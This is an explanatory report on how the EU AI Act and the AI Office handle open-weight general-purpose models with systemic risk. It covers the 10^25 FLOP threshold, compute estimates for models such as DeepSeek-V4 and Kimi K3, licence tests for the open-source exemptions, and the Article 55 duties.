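# The EU AI Office's powers over open-weight general-purpose AI models with systemic risk

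## What is the AI Office, and why are open weights a special case for it?

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the European Union's executive, that supervises the developers of general-purpose AI models. These models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write, translate, program and answer questions, and other companies build them into their own products. The Office works under the AI Act, a 2024 EU law that puts duties on those who market such models in the EU, and heavier duties on those who market the most capable ones. The heavier duties apply whether a developer lets people use a model only through its own servers or publishes the model as files that anyone can download. The Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

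### What it means to publish weights

A model of this kind is a neural network, which consists of a fairly short set of instructions for doing arithmetic and a very long list of numbers, often hundreds of billions, that the instructions use. These numbers are called weights, or parameters. During training, the developer's computers adjust the weights repeatedly until the network's outputs come close to what the developer wants, and nearly everything the model has learned ends up in them. The weights are the expensive part to produce, but they are easy to copy because they are files.

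A developer that offers a model through its own servers keeps the model's weights to itself. Customers send requests through a web page, or from a program through an application programming interface (API), and the developer's machines run the model and return only the answer. The developer can therefore watch for misuse, add filters, close accounts, replace the model with a corrected version or switch it off. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on hardware they own or rent, without sending requests through the developer. They can also train the model further and change how it behaves.

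Publishing a model's weights is hard to undo because anyone who downloads the files can copy them, post them elsewhere, and run them without contacting the developer. The developer can take down its own download page, but existing copies keep working.

How much protection a downloaded model loses depends on where the developer put its safeguards. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, lists safeguards in connection with a different issue, a ban on AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent. Two of them shape the weights themselves: cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse certain requests. Every downloaded copy keeps their effects, although a user with some skill can often train the refusals away. Most of the others, such as content filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection, typically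 operate around the model on the developer's servers, so a download of the weights alone doesn't include them.

For providers "retaining effective control", for instance through a web interface, the legislators suggested that safeguards could include following up cases of misuse. They also asked for corrective measures when someone gets around the safeguards. These measures should be reasonable given how the provider released the system, for example as open source. None of this governs general-purpose models directly, but it suggests that EU lawmakers expect less after-the-fact correction from a developer that has released its model's weights.

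A model is "open-weight" if anyone can download its weights, whatever the licence. The AI Act uses a narrower category, the free and open-source model, whose licence must allow access, use, modification and distribution, and whose weights, architecture and usage information must all be public. A model released under a licence that bars certain uses may well be open-weight without being free and open-source. This distinction matters for some exemptions, but it doesn't affect whether the provider can get the files back after release.

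### The terms of the AI Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is meant to improve the EU's internal market and promote trustworthy AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. As a regulation, it applies directly in every Member State. Most of it concerns AI systems, meaning finished applications, and its rules depend on how a system is used. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page describes four levels of risk, from banned practices such as social scoring, through high-risk uses such as sorting job applications, to uses with little or no risk.

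A model is a component of an AI system. The European Commission explains in its FAQ that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. The AI Act covers general-purpose models separately in Chapter V, where the duties depend much more on what a model can do than on what any particular person does with it. This suits open-weight models because their developers can't know all the uses.

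Four definitions carry most of the weight, and the European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the official wording.

A **general-purpose AI model** can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and others can build it into many downstream systems. The definition applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", so publishing the weights does not take a model outside it. The European Commission's working test, in *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), is whether the model was trained with more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and can generate language, or images or video from text. The definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research or prototyping before marketing, but under *Recital 97* the duties apply once the developer places such a model on the market.

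A **systemic risk** is a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the model's developer through the companies that build on the model to the people who use their products. The European Commission counts loss of control over the model among these risks.

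A general-purpose model with systemic risk, or systemic-risk model for short, carries the heavier duties. The standard for high-impact capabilities changes each year because it depends on the most advanced models at the time. The law also presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training compute exceeds a set amount. The part of the definition about risks that spread fits open weights rather closely, because any dangerous capability in the file is also in every copy, and the developer cannot correct them all.

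A **provider** is the person or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. It can be a company, a public authority or an individual. The European Commission noted in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that a provider can be based anywhere in the world.

**Placing on the market** is the first supply of a model for distribution or use in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity". The supply can be paid or free, so giving away weights can count if the activity is commercial. A company that gives away weights in order to sell hosting or support for them seems clearly to be acting commercially. A student who posts a small model for a course probably isn't, and some cases in between will be harder to classify, such as a research institute with industrial sponsors.

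The word "first" matters for open weights because a company places an open-weight model on the market by uploading it, and at that moment it loses control over the copies people download. With a hosted model, the company keeps supplying the service after placing it on the market and could stop at any time.

### The Commission and its AI Office

The Commission holds the powers over general-purpose models. Article 88 of the Act, which RGPD's *Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* reproduces, gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce" Chapter V and requires it to entrust these tasks to the AI Office. Article 3 treats every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission.

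The AI Office is part of the European Commission, not a separate agency. The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* set it up within the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology, under that department's annual management plan. The Office collects complaints, tests models, investigates possible infringements and helps to prepare decisions, but the Commission makes the decisions. When people write that the AI Office can fine a company, they mean that the Commission can, based on the Office's work. A company that wanted to challenge the fine in court would have to sue the Commission.

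*Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (Marcelin, 2026), describes the Act's enforcement as a hybrid, shared between Member States and the Commission. Enforcement is more centralised for general-purpose models, where only the Commission has enforcement powers. A national authority worried about a model can ask the Commission to use these powers if the authority's own work makes that necessary, but can't use them itself. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council restated the Commission's exclusive competence and widened the Office's remit over AI systems that a company builds on a model from its own corporate group.

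The European Commission's decision founding the Office also requires it to speed up the roll-out of trustworthy AI, work with startups, and set up a forum with the open-source community on the safe development and use of open models. The officials who would prepare an order against an open-weight release therefore work for an office that is also supposed to encourage open development. This need not be a conflict, and it may mean that they know the field better, but it could affect how readily they would act.

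They are also few in number. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, mostly with technical backgrounds. The total overstates the Office's capacity for supervision, since the European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists units for robotics, health and innovation policy as well as for safety and compliance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

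### Three dates

The duties on providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. The gap comes from Article 113 of the Act (given as amended in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*), in which the legislators brought Chapter V forward by a year but left the article on fines and the provisions on investigating and correcting providers for the later date.

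During that year, providers had binding duties, but the Commission could not yet punish a breach. Instead, it held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission describes these talks as still its first choice and says its formal powers are for cases where talking is not enough. The Office soon began using those powers, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

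The third date is 2 August 2027, the deadline for providers to bring models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. An open-weight model released in the spring of 2025 is therefore still in its transition period, even though people have been free to copy it since its release.

The 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but it did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

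### Which texts bind

The documents that set out what providers must do don't have equal force. The AI Act and the Digital Omnibus that amends it rank highest. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the Member States, adopted both, and both bind everyone they address. Each opens with numbered recitals (such as Recital 97) that explain the articles. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital can't create a duty by itself.

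The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Implementing Regulation for short, ranks below these. It sets the procedure for testing models and for proceedings that may end in a fine, and according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* it entered into force on 10 August 2026. It is also binding, but the Commission wrote it under a mandate in the Act, which lets the Commission work out the details of powers the legislators gave it but not give itself new ones. This ranking matters for open weights in particular because the Implementing Regulation contains a provision on urgent orders to keep a model off the market.

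The other two documents are not binding. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the Act's definitions, including who counts as a provider and when someone who modifies a model becomes one. The Commission has committed to enforcing the Act according to this interpretation, so providers have good reason to follow the guidelines, but a court could interpret the Act differently.

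The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and delivered to the Commission on 10 July 2025, sets out one voluntary way to comply. More than 25 companies signed it in 2025, including Amazon, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Early application of the AI Act*. Signatories can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty than providers that prove compliance by other means. However, recital 41 of the 2026 amendment (available on EUR-Lex) gives such codes only "limited legal effect" and no presumption of conformity. A signatory can cite the Code as evidence that it complies, but the Commission can still find that it doesn't. The Code is nevertheless more important for open weights than its legal status suggests, because it gives providers a detailed procedure for deciding whether a model's risks are low enough to release it.

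### The question

The Commission can demand information and access to a model, fine its provider, and require the provider to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider hosts the model, such an order can change what every user is able to do within a day, even months after release. Once weights are published, the order can make the provider stop offering them, but it doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. A regulator that wants to keep a dangerous open-weight model out of circulation would therefore have to act before the upload, when nobody has been harmed and its evidence consists of test results and forecasts. Acting wrongly then would keep a useful model from researchers and small companies that might have no other way to get one, but by the time there is better evidence, an order may have little effect.

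## Which open-weight models count as posing systemic risk?

A provider has to assess and reduce systemic risks only if its model is classified as posing systemic risk, so the European Commission's influence over published weights starts with classification. According to the Commission's *Article 51* page, a model is classified this way if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model that does.

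A model's capabilities are hard to measure, and can't be measured at all before training, so the Act bases its presumption on cumulative training compute, with a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). In early 2025, the European Commission estimated that training on that scale costs tens of millions of euros. The Commission's *Recital 111* page describes compute as one of several approximations of capability, and 10^25 as an initial threshold that should change with the technology.

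Read literally, Article 51 also covers a model that matches the most advanced models with less compute, even if the Commission hasn't designated it. But the Commission tells providers in its FAQ that it doesn't expect them to notify it or follow the systemic-risk duties for a model below 10^25 FLOP unless it has designated that model. A court could read the article differently, but for now the Commission treats a model as posing systemic risk only if it reaches the threshold or has been designated.

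### From notification to the published list

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of it becoming known that the model will. Because companies reserve computing capacity well before they use it, the Commission's guidelines ask them to estimate total compute before the main training run and to notify the Commission then if the estimate exceeds the threshold. The notice can therefore arrive months before there are any weights to publish. Recital 112, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, calls this early warning especially important for planned open-source releases. A provider with a lower estimate has to keep checking the total as training goes on.

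The provider can contest the classification in the same notification. It has to show that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk, and the obvious argument is that the model isn't among the most advanced. It can support this with benchmark results or, if training hasn't finished, forecasts of them. Its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. That seems a demanding standard, especially for a model far above the threshold, because the Commission takes that margin into account.

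Safeguards don't help a provider avoid having its model classified as posing systemic risk. In the Commission's view, a model with good safeguards still presents systemic risks, and the safeguards are part of how the provider manages them.

Contesting the classification doesn't suspend the duties, so a provider that wants to publish weights while it waits for the Commission's answer must still comply with them. Article 52 sets no deadline for that answer. Before rejecting the provider's arguments, the Commission must send a draft decision, let the provider respond and give it access to the file. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

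The Commission can also designate a model as presenting systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from the scientific panel of independent experts that supports the AI Office. Annex XIII sets out the criteria the Commission must consider. Prighter's *Annex XIII* page lists the first four: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute (or a stand-in such as cost or energy use), and the kinds of input and output. The others cover benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools, and how many businesses and people use the model.

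The annex presumes that a model has a high impact because of its reach once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This test suits hosted services, where customers open accounts, much better than downloadable weights, which a company can get from a public site or another company without registering with the developer. The Commission could still use download counts or traffic through hosting companies as evidence of reach, but it would have to show a high impact without relying on the presumption.

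A provider whose model has been designated as posing systemic risk can ask for reassessment six months after the decision, if it has "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

Article 52 also requires the Commission to ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published and to keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. In early December 2026, neither such a list nor any official notice that the Commission had designated an open-weight model was easy to find, though either may exist. Notifications go to the Commission, and the law doesn't require their publication. In its account of its enforcement powers, the Commission mentions information it has received from providers of the most advanced models but doesn't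 name any model. Outsiders therefore have to estimate which open-weight models count as posing systemic risk.

### Estimating training compute

The usual estimate multiplies three numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, the network performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to produce its output. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter.

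The Commission's guidelines give this formula for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Most of the leading open-weight models are now mixture-of-experts models, which have many groups of parameters, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, states the convention for such models, which is to count only the active parameters, meaning those the model uses for a given token. The Commission's more general method has the same effect, since it counts the operations that the training run performs.

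Two older models show how much this matters. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, is a dense model with 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is nearly four times the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion per token. Its successor R1 has the same two figures, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). With about 14.8 trillion training tokens, the estimate for V3 is:

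6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about a third of the threshold. Using the total number of parameters by mistake would give 6.0 × 10^25, well above the threshold.

The formula covers only the main training run, but the legal test uses cumulative compute. Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider should also count the compute used for later training and for generating any synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, including samples it discards. A provider that starts from existing weights should add the compute used to produce them. Providers can leave out safety testing, failed experiments and the training of reward models, which score another model's answers during training.

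It can also leave out the compute used to train a "parent" model in distillation, where a developer trains one model to imitate another. A developer could therefore pass on some of the capabilities of a model trained with a lot of compute to a model that counts as using far less. The estimate only has to be accurate to within 30%, in the provider's best judgement.

### The open-weight models of 2026

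Chinese companies make many of the most widely used open-weight models. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of AI systems, were all Chinese and open-weight. Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai made them. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3 that month.

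Developers have published both inputs to the formula for some of the leading models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives them for DeepSeek's two current models, and *Kimi K2* (2025) gives them for Moonshot's earlier one. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes further training of K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens. The model card on Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page gives that model's parameters. The estimates in the table come from the formula and are not official figures.

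| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | 32 billion | about 30.5 trillion, with K2's | 5.9 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
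| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 104 billion | no figure | over 10^25 if above 16 trillion tokens |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's main training run was only 3% short of the threshold. DeepSeek then trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, and distilled them into a single model. The specialists appear to be parent models, so DeepSeek could probably exclude their training compute. The final distillation does count because it changes the released model's weights. If it took more than about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, V4-Pro exceeds the threshold. With a 30% margin of error, DeepSeek could honestly report a figure above or below the threshold.

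Kimi K3 is very likely over the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It would need only about 16 trillion training tokens to cross it, barely more than Moonshot used for K2 and half of what DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. With 30 trillion tokens, it would be at about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. K3 is also the strongest candidate on capability. It came second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, an evaluation of agentic knowledge work, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. If K3 is over the threshold, Moonshot had to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that it would be, probably before training began.

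The Commission treats every version that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model, whatever the provider calls it. Compute therefore adds up across versions, and further training could push a model family over the threshold for systemic risk after its first weights are public. Treating versions as one model can also delay compliance. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, shortly before the duties began, so K2.5 might have until August 2027 to comply even though it came out in 2026. It's debatable whether this should hold when the second round of training is about as large as the first.

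### Capable models below the threshold

Developers of open-weight models have strong reasons to get more out of less compute. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, told the World Economic Forum that the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" and had to focus on research and efficiency (Fortune, 2026). The research organisation Epoch AI found that Anthropic had spent over ten times as much on compute in a year as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined.

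The efficiency gains are large. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that DeepSeek-V4-Flash performs about as well on reasoning tasks as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, two leading closed models of late 2025. By the estimate above, training it took a quarter of the threshold compute. Llama 3.1 405B used about fifteen times as much compute as V4-Flash and performs far worse, yet the Act presumes that Llama, and not V4-Flash, is among the most advanced models.

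A model like V4-Flash counts as posing systemic risk only if the Commission designates it. A provider whose model crosses the threshold has systemic-risk duties from that moment, and if it fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model and fine the provider. A provider whose model is below the threshold has no such duties until the Commission informs it of a designation, and it doesn't have to tell the Commission about the model beforehand. Much of the evidence for designation, such as independent test results and user numbers, appears only once people are using the model. If the weights are open, those people may already have their own copies by then.

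Article 52 does not clearly prevent the Commission from designating a model before its weights are released. Some developers first offer a model through their own servers, which gives outsiders a chance to test it. Moonshot AI did this with K3, and promised in its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), to release the full weights by 27 July. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on model architectures, gives 16 July as the date the model became available and 26 July as the date the weights followed. Ten days would give the Commission very little time to test a model, hear its provider and adopt a reasoned decision.

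The Commission would also have to show that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Capability could be harder to show than impact. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the best open-weight models four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026, and in October Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. A provider could reasonably argue that a model several months behind doesn't match the most advanced ones, and a provider whose open-weight model is over the threshold could use the same argument to rebut the presumption.

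This seems to be a weakness in the definition, at least for open weights. Because the bar rises with the most advanced models, a capability that brought a closed model under the heavier duties in January might not bring an open-weight model under them in June, even though the open-weight provider can't watch for misuse. The best defence of a moving bar is probably that society adapts, for example by fixing the software flaws that earlier models could find. The European Commission has mentioned such adaptation as a reason why the covered models may change. But a few months seems less likely to be enough time to adapt to biological weapons risks than to software risks.

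Impact may be the more promising basis. The Commission has said that models below the threshold may pose systemic risks through their reach or through software that others build to let them use tools. The OpenRouter ranking suggests that several open-weight models have considerable reach, although it covers only one marketplace and isn't specific to the EU.

### The dispute over 10^25

The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's Safety and Security chapter worried that the threshold would cover too many models. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. They thought 10^25 FLOP might have been right when the Act passed and only a handful of models exceeded it, but cited estimates that hundreds would do so within a few years. They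 wanted the Commission to update the threshold, create a fast way to contest the presumption, explore measures other than compute, and announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier.

The Commission has done part of this. Its guidelines, published about a week later, explain how to contest the presumption but set no deadline, so a fast answer isn't guaranteed. It also published outside research on compute thresholds, high-impact capabilities and reach, among six reports meant to inform the Act's implementation (European Commission, 2025). The compute threshold was still 10^25 in the Act as of 27 July 2026, after the Digital Omnibus.

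Article 51 requires the Commission to change the compute threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. This doesn't take a new law, only a delegated act, which the Commission adopts itself and the Parliament or the Council can block. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports, citing an internal document, that new criteria for designation weren't a priority. The Commission can still designate models under the existing criteria in Annex XIII, but providers have less guidance on when it might do so.

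Compute has the advantages that a provider can estimate it before training and the Commission can check the estimate against hardware records. A capability test would come much closer to release because it requires a trained model. In its guidelines, the Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" but still considers it the most suitable basis for deciding which models are general-purpose.

Raising the threshold would address the chairs' concern about numbers but would leave more open-weight models below it. At 10^26 FLOP, every model in the table with a known token count would fall below the threshold, and Kimi K3 would stay above it only if Moonshot had trained it on more than 160 trillion tokens, nearly five times what DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. The Commission would then probably depend on designation for every model in the table.

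Recital 111 allows thresholds to take into account how a provider will place a model on the market. The Commission could instead keep a lower compute threshold for models whose weights the provider plans to publish, or add a capability test for them. A lower threshold would preserve the early notice, but it would put the heavier duties on more small developers and research groups, including some whose models are far from the frontier. A capability test would spare most of them, but the notice would come later.

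## What do the open-source exemptions cover, and what changes when they lapse?

Three open-source exemptions in the AI Act matter here: Article 2(12) for finished AI systems, Article 53(2) for documentation about models, and Article 54(6) for the EU representative that foreign providers must appoint. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists another, Article 25(4), but it concerns suppliers of other components for high-risk systems. None of these exemptions lets the provider of a systemic-risk model skip testing it or reducing its risks.

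The amended text of Article 2(12), on Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* page, exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act, unless they are high-risk, involve prohibited practices, or fall under Article 50's transparency rules. Those rules cover chatbots and generators of text, images, audio or video, so most of what people build on a general-purpose model stays within the Act even if they release it under such a licence. The exemption also doesn't help the developer of the underlying model, because it applies only to AI systems.

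The European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out four basic duties for model providers. A provider must keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and test results, which the AI Office and national authorities can request. It must give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Article 53(2) exempts providers of free and open-source models from the first two duties.

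Article 54 requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the market. Article 54(6) exempts providers from this duty under the same conditions.

An open-source provider must therefore always have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. The policy must include a way to identify and respect rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining. The European Commission's *Recital 104* page explains that publishing a model openly doesn't necessarily reveal much about its training data or how the developer dealt with copyright. The provider must also cooperate with the Commission, whatever the model's licence.

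### Which licences qualify

The Act doesn't define "open-source", which gives the Commission some flexibility in interpreting the term, as the law firm Orrick noted in *The EU AI Act* (2024). *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a paper on how companies might avoid the Act's requirements, warned that this invited "open-washing", where a firm claims the exemption but withholds parts of the technology or its documentation, or limits access through sign-up forms and restrictive licences. The Commission's guidelines closed much of this gap a month later.

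Under the guidelines, a model qualifies for the exemptions only if its licence grants the rights to access, use, modify and redistribute it. The provider can require credit and can require that any redistribution be on the same terms. It can verify users for safety reasons, as long as it doesn't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. It can't limit the model to research or non-commercial use, or demand a separate licence from companies above a certain size.

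The provider must publish usage information with the model's weights and architecture. This includes the model's input and output types, its capabilities and limitations, and what others need to know to integrate it into their systems.

Finally, the provider must not charge for the model or otherwise monetise it. Under the guidelines, charging businesses but not academics counts as monetisation, as does requiring users to buy support to get access. Optional paid support does not. A company can therefore act commercially, which brings its model under the Act, without monetising the model in a way that ends the exemptions. But *Recital 103* of the Act is stricter. It treats technical support and other services related to a component as monetisation, without distinguishing optional ones. A court that relied on the recital could deny some companies exemptions that the Commission would allow.

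The MIT and Apache-2.0 licences pass the test fairly easily. Such licences grant broad rights to reuse a work, provided that people who pass it on include the licence text and keep the copyright and attribution notices (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*). The guidelines allow these conditions.

Many developers leave out the licence documents, though. Of 4,077 models on the sharing platform Hugging Face that carried a permissive licence label, Jewitt and colleagues found that only 4.2% included the full licence text, and 3.2% included both the text and a copyright notice. They argue that a label alone leaves the permission legally uncertain. The Commission seems unlikely to deny an exemption over a missing file that takes minutes to add, but a developer that wants to rely on the exemption has little reason to leave it out.

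Meta's Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 models are open-weight, but they never qualified for the exemptions, so they had none to lose. Under the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*, a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out must ask Meta for a separate licence. Meta used the same user threshold for Llama 3.2. The Commission's guidelines give almost exactly this clause as an example of one that disqualifies a licence. Meta also withholds the rights to any multimodal Llama 4 models (those that handle more than one kind of data, such as text and images) from people and companies based in the EU, though not from end users of products that contain them. That also looks incompatible with open access.

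Moonshot's Kimi K2 is a borderline case, but its licence probably passes. It is the MIT licence with one addition, which Willison (2026) quotes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*: products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the name "Kimi K2" prominently. Conditions triggered by scale count against a licence under the guidelines, but this one requires only attribution, which the guidelines allow.

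Clauses that forbid harmful uses are harder to judge. The guidelines state that a licence should not restrict use except by requiring attribution and redistribution on the same terms, but they also allow safety terms that are proportionate, objective and non-discriminatory. A ban on using the model to develop weapons would presumably be acceptable. A long use policy like Meta's, which also bans fake reviews and other fake engagement, might not be, even if the licence had no user threshold.

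Few publishers seem to have explained publicly how these rules apply to them. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched over 4.2 million description pages for models, datasets and applications on Hugging Face and found relevant mentions of the AI Act on only 1,394. They suspect that some publishers are relying on the open-source exemption, many of them wrongly, since licences and documentation are often missing. This is plausible, but the count is weak evidence of non-compliance, because the duties on general-purpose models don't apply to most uploads and a provider can comply without mentioning the Act on the model's page.

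### What returns and what Article 55 adds

Once a model counts as posing systemic risk, the open-source exemptions in Articles 53(2) and 54(6) no longer apply to it. Article 55 then imposes four further duties, on open and closed models alike. The text on Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* page shows that legislators kept this limit and the four duties when they amended the Act in July 2026.

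| Duty | Free and open-source, no systemic risk | Other open-weight, no systemic risk | Any systemic-risk model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is outside the EU | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
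| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity (Article 55) | No | No | Yes |

If a model crosses the compute threshold during training, its provider has some time before release to write the documentation and appoint a representative. If the Commission designates the model after release, the provider has to document training that it has already finished. Article 54 also requires the provider to appoint a representative before placing the model on the market, which is no longer possible. The article should probably be read as requiring the appointment promptly after designation, but it sets no deadline for this case.

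The Article 55 duties, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page, do not mention licences or how a provider releases its model, but in practice they affect open-weight models rather differently.

The provider must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, where testers try to elicit harmful behaviour. For an open-weight model, a good evaluation should arguably include retraining the model to remove its refusals, since users can do this too.

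The provider must assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use. Use includes what other people do with their own copies, so the provider of an open-weight model has to foresee this and do most of the mitigation before publication.

**Incident reporting.** The provider must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider of an open-weight model has no logs from downloaded copies, so it will mostly hear about incidents from users, researchers or the press.

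The provider must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Before publication, this means guarding the weights as closely as any other developer would, because a thief could release them before the provider has finished its safety work. After publication, there is little point in guarding those weights against theft, but the provider still has to protect unreleased versions and should prevent tampering with the official download.

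The Code of Practice fills in these duties for providers that sign it.

### Is losing the exemptions the main burden?

Systemic-risk classification burdens open-source providers more by adding the Article 55 duties than by removing their exemptions. Suppose Moonshot's Kimi K3 is over the threshold and would otherwise qualify for the exemptions. If the exemptions covered systemic-risk models, Moonshot would not have to prepare two sets of documents or appoint a representative. It would still have to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report incidents and secure the weights, because Article 55 has no open-source exemption to extend. A provider with a licence like Llama's, which never had the exemptions, takes on the same Article 55 duties when its model is classified.

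The documentation duties that return also shouldn't cost much to meet, compared with a training run worth tens of millions of euros. A provider that qualified for the exemptions has already published its model's architecture and usage information, and both DeepSeek and Moonshot have written long technical reports on earlier models. The AI Office can also ask for details of the training process, the compute used and the results of testing. It could learn K3's training compute, for instance, which outsiders can only estimate, and such information probably matters more than the added expense to the provider.

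According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the representative must check that the provider has met its duties, keep the documentation for ten years, and answer to the AI Office on the provider's behalf. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must end its mandate and immediately tell the Office why. A Chinese or American developer might object to this requirement more than to the paperwork.

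Even so, most of the burden comes from Article 55, particularly the duty to mitigate risks, which could lead a provider to delay a release, change the model or keep the weights private. The missing documents would not by themselves be a reason to keep the weights private, since the provider could write them.

### Should open-source providers be exempt?

While the Act was still a draft, EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, joined other companies and nonprofits in a paper that warned of "impractical barriers" and disadvantages for people who contribute to open AI development. The signatories asked legislators to clarify that developing components collaboratively and sharing them in public repositories doesn't subject developers to the Act's requirements. They got part of what they asked for. Recital 103 states that sharing through an open repository isn't in itself monetisation,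 but it doesn't exempt everything shared there from the Act.

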